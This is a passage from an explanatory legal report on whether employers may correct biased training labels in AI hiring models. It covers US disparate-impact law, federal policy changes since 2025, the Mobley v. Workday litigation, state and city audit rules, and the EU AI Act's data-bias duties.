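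The argument for allowing employers to correct the labels is that no applicant has a score at that stage, so no result is altered, and the finished model applies one rule to everyone. *Ricci* also does not bar employers from considering race when they design a test. Some scholars, including Harned and Wallach in *Stretching Human Laws to Apply to Machines*, argue that methods using group membership only in training could avoid the legal problem.

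Two other legal scholars defend such corrections on different grounds. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, argues that building race into the design of a fair algorithm can be lawful as voluntary affirmative action, and that neither *Ricci* nor the 1991 ban should rule it out. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, objects to the affirmative action label because it implies that a correction discriminates against White applicants and needs special justification. She would first ask whether the correction discriminates at all, since removing an unfair disadvantage needn't give anyone a preference.

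Kim's argument seems most persuasive when the employer has good evidence of the penalty. If new raters who don't know employees' sex score the women 0.1 higher on average, adding that 0.1 back removes only an advantage that men should never have had. The argument is weaker for Jiang and Nachum's re-weighting under demographic parity, which looks more like balancing the numbers than correcting a known error, because it keeps increasing the weight on women's good labels until selection rates match.

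The 1991 ban doesn't cover age, and the Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics Land Systems v. Cline* (2004) that federal age discrimination law doesn't stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. Sariola and colleagues' repair of older applicants' callbacks is therefore easier to defend than the same repair would be for women or Black applicants, at least under federal law.

An employer can re-rate everyone, change the target for everyone or limit the model to job-relevant criteria. None of these changes a label because of the person's group, so the employer avoids the question of whether the law allows such changes.

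### Federal policy since April 2025

President Trump set federal policy against disparate impact on 23 April 2025 with Executive Order 14281, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). According to the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules and to review pending cases that rely on them.

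The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has followed with an enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 that favours disparate treatment cases, as the law firm AGG notes in *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action*. In July 2026 it also proposed to stop requiring employers to report the demographics of their workforces (EEOC, 2026). In October it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

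Another change is directly relevant to label correction. The EEOC has rescinded its 1979 guidelines on when an employer that found an adverse impact could voluntarily take race or sex into account to address it. Employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on those guidelines as a defence (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026). Supreme Court decisions allowing some voluntary affirmative action still stand, so Bent's argument remains viable, but an employer that relies on it now takes a greater risk.

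The EEOC may next rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines. The federal regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026, effective in January 2027, but no final rule had appeared when the National Law Review described the plan. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The change would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. Without the Guidelines, a vendor that accepts a slightly less accurate model to reach a ratio of 0.8 would have less official support for its choice.

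The Justice Department has also argued that selection procedures are "presumptively job-related", which would make it much harder for applicants to win. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders replied that the department relies heavily on Justice Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined.

None of this repeals the 1991 statute. The executive branch can stop bringing disparate impact cases, but applicants can still bring their own.

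### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most closely watched private case concerns Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley and three other named applicants allege that its screening tools discriminate, including through disparate impact by race, age and disability. They are suing Workday rather than the employers that rejected them.

In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California preliminarily allowed people to join the age claim against Workday as a group. She considered the central question to be whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On 22 June 2026 she allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood,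 in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, add that Workday can be directly liable under that law for its own part in screening. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to split it up and to reject wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI features scored most of these people. It also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't, and that the applicants' expert could not analyse age because the data contain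 no ages. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate, and without data on applicants' ages it will be hard to calculate even a selection ratio.

### State and city rules

New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit each year and publish the results. The audit compares sexes and races by selection rate or by the share of each group that scores above the median. The city doesn't set a ratio that a tool must reach, so employers don't have to achieve parity. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, and a state audit in December 2025 examined how well the city enforces the law (Mills 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

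Several states focus on the outcome. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, make an employer's bias testing relevant to its defence. These state rules may matter more as federal agencies withdraw.

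### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates training data more directly. It classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Under Article 10, their providers must:

- state their assumptions about what the data measure;
- examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination;
- take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

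A provider that trains on managers' ratings would therefore have to consider whether the ratings measure suitability. The Act also lets providers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. The Act doesn't require parity, calibration or any other particular fairness standard.

Under the original text, these duties applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for recruitment systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A provider should therefore check the amended text before relying on the original date.

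Being allowed to look for bias doesn't entitle an employer to favour one group. EU equality law allows some positive action, but the Court of Justice ruled in *Kalanke* (1995) against automatically preferring women over equally qualified men. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a preference for women among equally qualified candidates, provided that the employer considered each man's individual circumstances. A fixed bonus for women's scores would be hard to defend under either ruling. An employer could more easily argue that a correction backed by evidence of biased ratings creates no preference.
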